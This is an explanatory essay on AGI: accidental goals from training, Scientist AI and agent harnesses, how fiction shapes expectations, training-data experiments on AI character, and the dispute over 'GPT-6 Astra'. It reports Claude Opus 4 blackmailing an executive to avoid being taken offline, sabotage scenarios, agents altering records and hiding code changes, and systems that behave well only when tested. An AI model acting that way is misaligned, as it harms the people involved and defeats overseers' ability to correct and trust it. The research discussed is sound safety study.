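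### Goals that training produces by accident

Soares also claimed, with less argument, that although a system needs to pursue something to succeed at long tasks, this need not be what its developers trained it to pursue or what users ask for. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it did so by giving them desires for food, sex, warmth and admiration. When people invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been pursuing a large number of descendants for its own sake.

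If AI training works the same way, it will produce final goals that nobody set. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing system, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, is a small example. Ngo adds that such goals could grow in scale. A system that developers always reward for gathering resources in a simulation might develop the goal of gathering as many as possible. Similarly, some people try to influence the whole world, although evolution selected their ancestors for success in small groups.

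Critics can reply that evolution is a poor comparison, because it couldn't inspect or correct people's desires. Developers can test a model in new situations, retrain it and read much of its reasoning. A goal that merely correlates with the intended one may also be close enough to be harmless. These replies depend on how well the tests work, and a capable system with an unwanted goal might behave well only when it detects a test.

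Recent experience counts against a very close connection between long tasks and independent goals. The length of the tasks that models can complete half the time has grown from minutes to many hours since 2023, yet AI agents still mostly take their goals from the prompt. Critics have reasonably asked Soares's supporters to name a task that no AI system could do until it had more stubborn wants. Without an answer, it is hard to tell how far progress on long tasks should change anyone's mind. The strongest evidence for Soares's view would be agents that became harder to redirect as they got better at long tasks, even when their developers tried to keep them obedient.

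### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field without any single superintelligent agent. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as designing electronic circuits, translating, or developing and testing new services. The collection would be general because it could always produce a service for a task it couldn't yet do.

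In the billing example, one service would map the old database, a second would write the code to move it, and a third would test the code. A person would approve the result, and each service would stop when its part was done. None of the services would need a goal that lasted beyond the job. According to Branwen, Drexler accepted that agency has benefits but expected narrow tools to win economically.

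One difficulty is that someone or something has to keep the whole project on course. If a person does this, she slows the project down, as in the calculation above. If another service does it, the services together may be an agent. Ngo notes that his six features need not be in a single neural network, so a group of systems could plan and adapt even if no member did both.

The industry has also moved away from narrow services in one respect, since companies now use the same language model for programming, translation and much else. But they mostly use it as Drexler described, for limited jobs that start when a customer asks and stop when they are finished. His proposal works better as an account of how people could organise AI than as a prediction of which models they would build.

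### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a different way to have intelligence without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. The design has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine, which would work as follows:

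1. The system receives observations, including things that people have written. It treats these as facts to explain, not as behaviour to imitate.
2. The world model generates theories that could explain the observations. It gives more weight to a theory that was more plausible to begin with and that made the observations more likely.
3. Someone asks a question, such as how likely it is that a certain action will cause harm.
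4. The inference machine works out the answer under each theory and averages the answers according to the theories' weights.

In symbols, the last step is

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data), summed over all the theories.

Averaging makes the system cautious when it is unsure. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a table from the old billing database. One theory, with a weight of 95%, is that nothing uses the table any more, which puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. Another, with a weight of 5%, is that the payroll program still reads it once a month, which puts the chance of harm at 40%. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 1%, it will block this one, whereas a system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for scientific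 research and, in this way, as a guardrail for AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways of affecting the world) together. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would deliberately lack goal-directedness and have greatly restricted affordances. They also want its predictions to be interpretable, so that people can keep checking how it reached each answer. They acknowledge that agentic behaviour could still arise in subtle ways. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. A system that learned to prefer such self-fulfilling forecasts would have begun to act on the world.

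Branwen's argument about learning also applies here, because a scientist who never does experiments learns slowly. Scientist AI could partly overcome this by estimating which experiment would be most informative and leaving people to carry it out. It would keep much of the benefit of choosing its own data, but it would have to wait for their results.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that anyone with access to it could make it into an agent by adding a harness. The harness would list the available actions, use Scientist AI to estimate how likely each is to get the billing system moved, carry out the one most likely to succeed, feed back the result and repeat the process. This takes very little code, and the combination would have most of Ngo's six features even though the predictor has no goals.

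A defender of Scientist AI can reply that the same predictor could check every action for harm, and that its owners could control access to it. Both safeguards depend on people choosing to use them. By the argument from competition, some would prefer not to, since a company that skipped the checks would finish sooner. Scientist AI may therefore be a safer component without making people any less likely to build AI that acts.

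But the resulting agent's goal would be written in the harness, where its owner could read and replace it, unlike an unintended goal picked up in training. If the owner set a terrible goal, she would be responsible for it.

Whether greater intelligence brings independent agency depends on how the harness prompts the predictor. If the prompt is for the action most likely to get the database moved, the answer depends on facts about the database. But if the prompt is for what a brilliant engineer would do next, the predictor has to simulate an engineer, who may have ambitions that nobody at the company chose. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3 could play an agent when it had only learned to predict text.

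## How fiction shapes what people expect of AGI

Writers imagined machines with general intelligence long before any company tried to build them. In many of the best-known stories, the machine has a will of its own, so fiction may be one reason people expect an AGI to be independent. The evidence for this influence is weaker than commentators often assume. There is now also some evidence that text about AI, including fiction, affects how language models behave.

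### Six fictional machines

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers out of something like living tissue. They can do nearly any job and remember whatever they read, but they never have an original idea, and at first they don't want anything. Then a scientist at the factory secretly alters some of them to be more like people, and they lead a revolt that kills all but one of the humans. Nobody gave the robots the goal of ruling the world, so they have independent agency.

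Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories partly in reaction to plots in which robots turn on their makers. His robots must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two laws. They can talk, reason and work unsupervised, but their manufacturer sets their final goals. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where that drive is as strong as its drive to obey. In some later stories, robots decide that protecting humanity comes before protecting any one person, which is close to revising a final goal.

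HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is harder to classify. HAL runs a spaceship, plays chess and reads lips. When he learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect him, he kills four of the five people on board. He seems to have developed a will to live, but the sequel, *2010*, attributes the killings to conflicting orders. HAL was built to process information without distorting or concealing it, yet officials had ordered him to hide the mission's aim from the two astronauts who were awake. Killing the crew would resolve the conflict because he would have nobody left to deceive.

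On this account, people set both of HAL's goals and he chose killing as a subgoal, so he would have autonomy but not independent agency. He might still have come to value his survival for its own sake, which one could test by asking him to give it up for the people he serves. The film *2010* (1984) more or less runs this test. HAL goes ahead with a launch after his designer truthfully tells him that it will probably destroy him but is the crew's only way to escape.

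In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet is a military computer that controls American strategic weapons. It becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. Survival seems to be a final goal that nobody gave it, although a defence system might also try to stay on so that it can keep doing its job.

Samantha, in *Her* (2013), starts as an operating system that sorts a lonely man's email. She composes music, falls in love with him and with hundreds of other people, and finally leaves with the other operating systems for reasons he can't follow. She is the clearest example of independent agency among the six, yet she never tries to harm anyone.

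The ship's computer in *Star Trek* answers questions on almost any subject and controls the ship, but it has no wishes and waits for a command. In one episode of *The Next Generation*, a crew member asks it for a fictional opponent who can defeat Data, the android officer. Because the request is badly worded, the obedient computer creates an independent agent, a conscious Professor Moriarty who soon has plans of his own.

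| Machine | Ability | A single self | Final goals no one set | A dated awakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots of *R.U.R.* | Most human work, without originality | No, there are many | Yes, after the alteration | No |
| Asimov's robots | Human level, higher in some stories | Each robot has one | Mostly no | No |
| HAL 9000 | At least human level in running the mission | Yes | Probably not, according to the sequel | No |
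| Skynet | Superhuman in war and engineering | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Samantha | Soon superhuman | Yes | Yes | No, she changes gradually |
| *Star Trek* computer | Very broad knowledge and control | Hardly | No | No |

All six fictional AIs have broad abilities, and most have a recognisable self. Many also seem, at least on first viewing, to have goals of their own. Only Skynet clearly combines all of these with a moment of awakening, but it is also one of the most familiar. Someone who expects AGI to be like Skynet will expect it to arrive on a particular day, whereas Greg Brockman of OpenAI has remarked that no clear moment came.

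Storytelling favours this combination. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), stories tend to need conflict, and film and television need bodies for actors to play. A machine with its own goals makes a better antagonist than one that waits for instructions. In a lecture summary, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, argues that people's hopes for AI require humanlike qualities, and that these same qualities would give machines "the autonomy to choose not to fulfil them". This may be true of a perfect friend, since a friend who could not refuse would hardly be a friend. It is less convincing for a machine that designs vaccines, which could do so without wanting to do anything else.

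### Hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope that AI will free them from work but fear that it will make them redundant. In each pair, whether people feel hope or fear depends on how much control they have. The study describes the content of these works and did not test whether anyone believes it.

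The same researchers then asked the public about the eight ideas in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, *Scary Robots*, 2019). Respondents who had heard of AI read one sentence about each idea. They said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The table counts only ratings in the top or bottom three points of a scale.

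| Idea | Heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine could let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
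| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Ease and immortality were the only ideas that excited more people than they worried. The researchers had meant the idea of a perfect friend as a hope, but it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

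The last row is the most relevant to independence. Cave and colleagues called the idea "Uprising", but the sentence respondents saw was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention goals or rebellion. Respondents could have agreed with it whether they pictured an obedient superintelligence or Skynet, so the survey can't show how many British people expected AI to have a will of its own.

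The survey also does not show that fiction was the source of these ideas. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues say is too few to draw conclusions from. Men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising (48% against 39%). The researchers suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys, but many other differences between men and women could explain it.

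### Whether fiction changes what people believe

The Royal Society's report claims more broadly that stories about AI affect research, regulation and public confidence. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, who compared AI with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. They pointed out that British newspapers often illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. The report's claim is based on informed opinion rather than measurement, and the Royal Society called for a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers.

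In an American survey, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader and colleagues found that people who thought films and television portray AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a surveillance tool. This is only a correlation, so the films may have shaped what people expected, or people who already expected such AI may have found the films realistic.

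Fears of intelligent machines also predate HAL and Skynet, which is a reason not to attribute them too heavily to films. Oxford University Press (2018) recounts in a blog post that newspapers in Alan Turing's day warned that humans could become extinct, "victims of their own brain products". One called the pilot model of his ACE computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Earlier fiction such as *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* may have influenced these reports, but a powerful new machine might have frightened people in the years after Hiroshima anyway.

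Experiments can separate cause from correlation by randomly assigning what people see. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel gave visitors a short science fiction story, a factual leaflet, or nothing before they met a humanlike robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. Fiction can therefore make people more comfortable with machines as well as more afraid of them, though this study showed the effect only over a few minutes and with one robot.

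A much larger experiment used news headlines instead of fiction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed them to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present problems such as bias. This is good evidence that a brief message can change what people say shortly afterwards. It doesn't show what a lifetime of films does, and researchers can't test that by randomly assigning people to grow up with or without films like *The Terminator*.

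Public opinion has also changed since the British survey. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over a year. The metaphors increasingly portrayed AI as warm and human. By then many people had used a chatbot, and those conversations may have influenced them more than any film. A chatbot that uses the word "I" can give people the idea that a machine has a self as easily as HAL can.

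### Japan

Most of this evidence comes from a few countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) notes that surveys of attitudes to AI have often covered Western, English-speaking countries such as the US and the UK. These are usually contrasted with Japan. According to the Royal Society, the typical intelligent machine in the British media is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Japanese fiction presents AI more often as a friend or a tool than as a servant. An early example is Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of a manga that began in 1952. Cave and colleagues add that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend.

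Japan's friendlier attitudes to robots might come from its religions, its industries or the age of its population, which also differ from Britain's, rather than from its friendlier stories. The attitudes may also differ less than people assume. Bartneck and colleagues gave a questionnaire about robots to 467 people in seven countries in 2007, and found the Japanese less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of a robot dog, so the sample wasn't representative, but the results still count against the simple explanation that stories like Doraemon made the Japanese fonder of robots.

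The stories are also more varied than the contrast implies. In the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that a government agency made for espionage declares itself a life form and asks for political asylum. In the British writer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds run a whole civilisation.

### The argument against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that we have no reason to think any expectations people take from fiction are correct. When he started to explain advanced AI, people had often replied, "Oh, you mean like the *Terminator* movies".

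His first objection is that writers choose events because they are interesting. He borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch.

The second objection applies even to a writer who tries hard to be realistic. A forecaster can spread her confidence over many possibilities, but a novelist has to pick one for every detail. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In information theory, singling out this plot from the alternatives takes 10 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky puts the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, at about 100 bits. Nearly all the work is in finding a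 reason to consider that scenario at all, and someone who opens a discussion by asking whether it will happen has skipped that work.

Films also shape which questions people ask about AGI. If a discussion begins with *The Terminator*, people tend to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how its behaviour might depend on the way people build it. They also tend to assume that an AI would have its own goals, because the machines in the film do.

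Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the events of films more like something that once happened on another planet than like prophecy. He notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But people will reply to an argument about AI with "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if citing a precedent. He caught himself doing the same when somebody used a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

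### Stories as thought experiments

Fiction can serve as a thought experiment, as Searle's imagined room does. A thought experiment can show that two things are separable, or that a principle has a consequence its supporters hadn't noticed. The *Star Trek* computer illustrates broad ability without goals, and "Runaround", in which a robot circles a pool on Mercury, shows that two sensible rules may combine into a useless action. Neither story is evidence of how likely such a machine is, so using them this way is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument against generalising from fiction.

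Fiction has sometimes identified real problems. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the story in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to warn that a machine may give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. AI researchers now treat this as a serious technical problem. HAL's conflicting orders are another example, since developers today have to decide what a model should do when its instructions conflict.

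Still, the author of a story decides how it ends. Some readers have accused Yudkowsky himself of slipping in fictional evidence, because he has argued about AI through invented dialogues in which events prove one speaker right. A thought experiment works only if the reader can check the reasoning without relying on the ending.

People sometimes forget that Asimov's laws of robotics were written for fiction. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes Dihal calling them "a storytelling device", and she finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. The laws repeatedly cause trouble in Asimov's stories, which makes them an odd model for policy.

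The opposite mistake is to reject an argument because it resembles a story, instead of checking it like any other. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece, dismisses Bostrom's paperclip example as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's poem about an enchanted broom that won't stop fetching water. As in Bostrom's example, somebody gives the broom its goal, and the apprentice's difficulty in stopping it doesn't depend on magic.

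### What language models learn from stories about AI

Stories about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. Language models learn to predict text that includes a great deal of writing about AI. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model has to predict what such a character would do next. If the AIs in its training data mostly deceive people and resist being switched off, the model may predict that this one will too, and an AI agent would then act on that prediction. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares this to parents telling their toddlers about nearly every bad decision in history and only occasionally mentioning a good one.

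Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design but read different amounts about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that contained certain words related to AI or to hostile non-human minds. This took out about 9% of the main training text.
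- Two more models read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificial documents. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations chose to do the wrong thing, and in the other they chose to do the right thing.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

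| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than documents about badly behaved AI. Adding more of the latter raised the rate of bad answers by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. A model that guessed at random would give bad answers 50% of the time, so even the worst result looks more like random choice than a tendency to choose bad behavior. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents, which is more impressive because it shows that what the model learned carried over to new situations.

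The effect outlasted the next stage of training, in which developers teach a model to be a helpful and safe assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, removing every frightening story from the training data could be a mistake.

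These results concern writing about AI in general. The filter removed news and research along with novels, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from fiction. The artificial documents were mostly short and factual in style, though some were passages of science fiction. When the researchers tried long stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the improvement was much smaller. They suspect that most of the text was plot and scenery, and that a small model couldn't apply a gentle story to a question about sabotage.

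There are other reasons for caution. The models were far weaker than current ones and could not work as AI agents, so they chose between two written options instead of acting. Training runs were expensive, and the researchers couldn't repeat them to see how much the results varied by chance.

### Anthropic's stories for Claude

Anthropic has tried something similar with much more capable models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had control of a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to take it offline and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the company's later explanation that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...".

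In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools. They think that when Claude was put in charge of an email account, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters before its safety training. They consider science fiction the most likely source of those expectations but did not trace the behaviour to particular texts.

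In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The model seems to have learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the character Claude.

To change a model's expectations, researchers generated stories about AIs that behave admirably and trained the model on them before its conversational training. None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, the stories lowered the rate of sabotage from over 65% to around 45%. Stories combined with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

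Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories showed an AI applying explicit principles. This doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement without stories about AI, by training Claude on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. The average rate of bad behaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the research, concludes that teaching a model to explain why an action is right works better than only showing it the right action.

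If the explanation is correct, it is harder to say whose goals these are. Nobody at Anthropic intended Claude to protect itself by blackmail, so a lasting goal of survival would meet the minimal condition for independent agency. But a tendency that weakens when the AI in the scenario has a different name looks more like playing a part than having a final goal, although the blackmail would harm the executive either way.

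Better stories may not be enough. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests but new failures in simulated workplaces, where AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. These failures resemble ordinary office misconduct more than anything Skynet does, and models' training data also includes plenty of writing about office misconduct.

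## Why the same model is called AGI by some and not by others

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Over the next two weeks, some well-informed people said it was AGI, others said it was not, and others said the question had no answer, though they were mostly looking at the same test results.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stopped short of declaring Astra to be AGI. He said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said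 the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's claim is hard to refute because it covers three models and includes no definition of AGI.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He credited 100,000 of his company's chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips. This makes him a poor judge of whether AGI has arrived, though he could still be right.

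TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had meant only that AI could build a company briefly worth $1 billion, a test that the podcaster Lex Fridman had suggested. Huang pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever", according to Fortune (2026). In September he gave no definition, so it is unclear whether he thought Astra had met a higher standard or the same one.

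### Who disagreed, and why

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But he also wrote that reports suggested "a genuine advance", in a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum. He felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. However, he doesn't accept that its test results show general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

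Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, he told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a more basic objection in the same article. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the claim.

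Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two founders of AGI research, gave their views to Musser. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. This is a weak objection if AGI means human-level ability, since a system could match Goertzel without surpassing him. His complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is more serious. Bach objected to how much text and computing power current models need.

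ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, also declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI. ARC Prize had expected people to keep solving the benchmark's games in fewer moves than AI systems, but with OpenAI's preferred settings Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra scored only 62.7%.

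Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists what he thinks is missing, including the ability to keep learning from experience, better memory and more consistent results.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's research conferences, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

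Many of the proposed tests are old and have never been run on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. This test is closely related to Goertzel's complaint about creativity, so a result for Astra would have been useful.

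Other proposals on the list include the Robot Student Test, the Employment Test and the coffee test. People often attribute the coffee test to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* It requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A language model would need a robot body to attempt this, and might fail because of the body.

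It would also be a mistake to credit Astra with other models' work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. This distinction matters if the claim is that Astra itself is AGI, but less under OpenAI's charter, because several systems together could meet the charter's definition.

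### The ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a description in plain language.

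If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The bet favours Brundage on average only if the probability of success, *p*, satisfies

2,000 × *p* > 20,000 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

Three of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. A reader commenting on their post objected that these come closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Brundage wins only if a system can do eight of the ten tasks, so it would have to do at least one of these three, which hardly any human could.

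Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since Marcus also helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The accusation is partly unfair because the bet is older than that definition and much older than Astra, and its criteria were meant to cover both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as strong evidence of generality. A system could therefore be general without passing, so failing the ten tasks is weak evidence that Astra isn't AGI.

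### Astra under four kinds of definition

The table shows how Astra fares under four kinds of AGI definition. The figures for mathematics and computer work come from OpenAI, as reported by the AGI Society.

| What AGI requires | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and reaching goals | Plausible but unproven | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | The games are simple and closed-ended, and the score ignores earlier practice |
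| A human cognitive profile | Unknown | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 across all ten domains |
| Unsupervised work | Probably not yet | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench | These tests sample computer work, not most paid work |
| Independent agency | Not shown | Astra works out for itself how to win unfamiliar games | Testers set every task, so the results can't reveal a final goal that no one else set |

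The verdict on unsupervised work is the most negative because a company could hardly leave a system alone with tasks it fails so often. That verdict is still only probable, because the tests may be harder than ordinary office work and the system's score means little without a human score on the same tasks.

Independent agency played almost no part in the experts' dispute, and none of the objections above is that Astra lacks goals of its own. Brockman told Stratechery that human oversight and control should last "forever", so he clearly wasn't announcing an independent machine. Someone who expects AGI to resemble Skynet will deny that Astra qualifies, but for a different reason from Walsh or Marcus.

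### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a way to recognise a dispute about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything.

Bach and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, would disagree about little except what counts as AGI. Both know that language models are trained on huge amounts of text and will attempt almost any task that someone can describe. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to a much wider range of abilities. Bach could accept that and still think the models learn too inefficiently to count as AGI.

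Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old passes the test because it concerns what Astra can do. Anyone with access to Astra could check it by comparing the model with a few children. But even if Walsh were right, people would still have to decide whether the meaning of "general intelligence" allows for a few trivial failures.

The argument over learning is partly about definitions and partly about facts. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, whereas current agents mostly write notes and reread them later. Brockman replied that whether a memory is stored in the model's parameters or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as the system can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably regard the scratchpad as a workaround. Whether notes count as memory depends on the definition, but for anyone thinking of employing an agent,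 the more important question is the factual one of how well it performs with notes after six months in a job.

### Essentially contested concepts

More facts might never settle whether a model is AGI. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Well-informed, clear-thinking people keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts because they use them both to describe things and to praise them.

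*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, argues that AGI has several of the features Gallie described. It is a term of praise, it has many parts, and rival groups use it knowing that others disagree. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the condition that rival groups agree on an example. The human mind seems the obvious example, but people disagree about which of its features matter.

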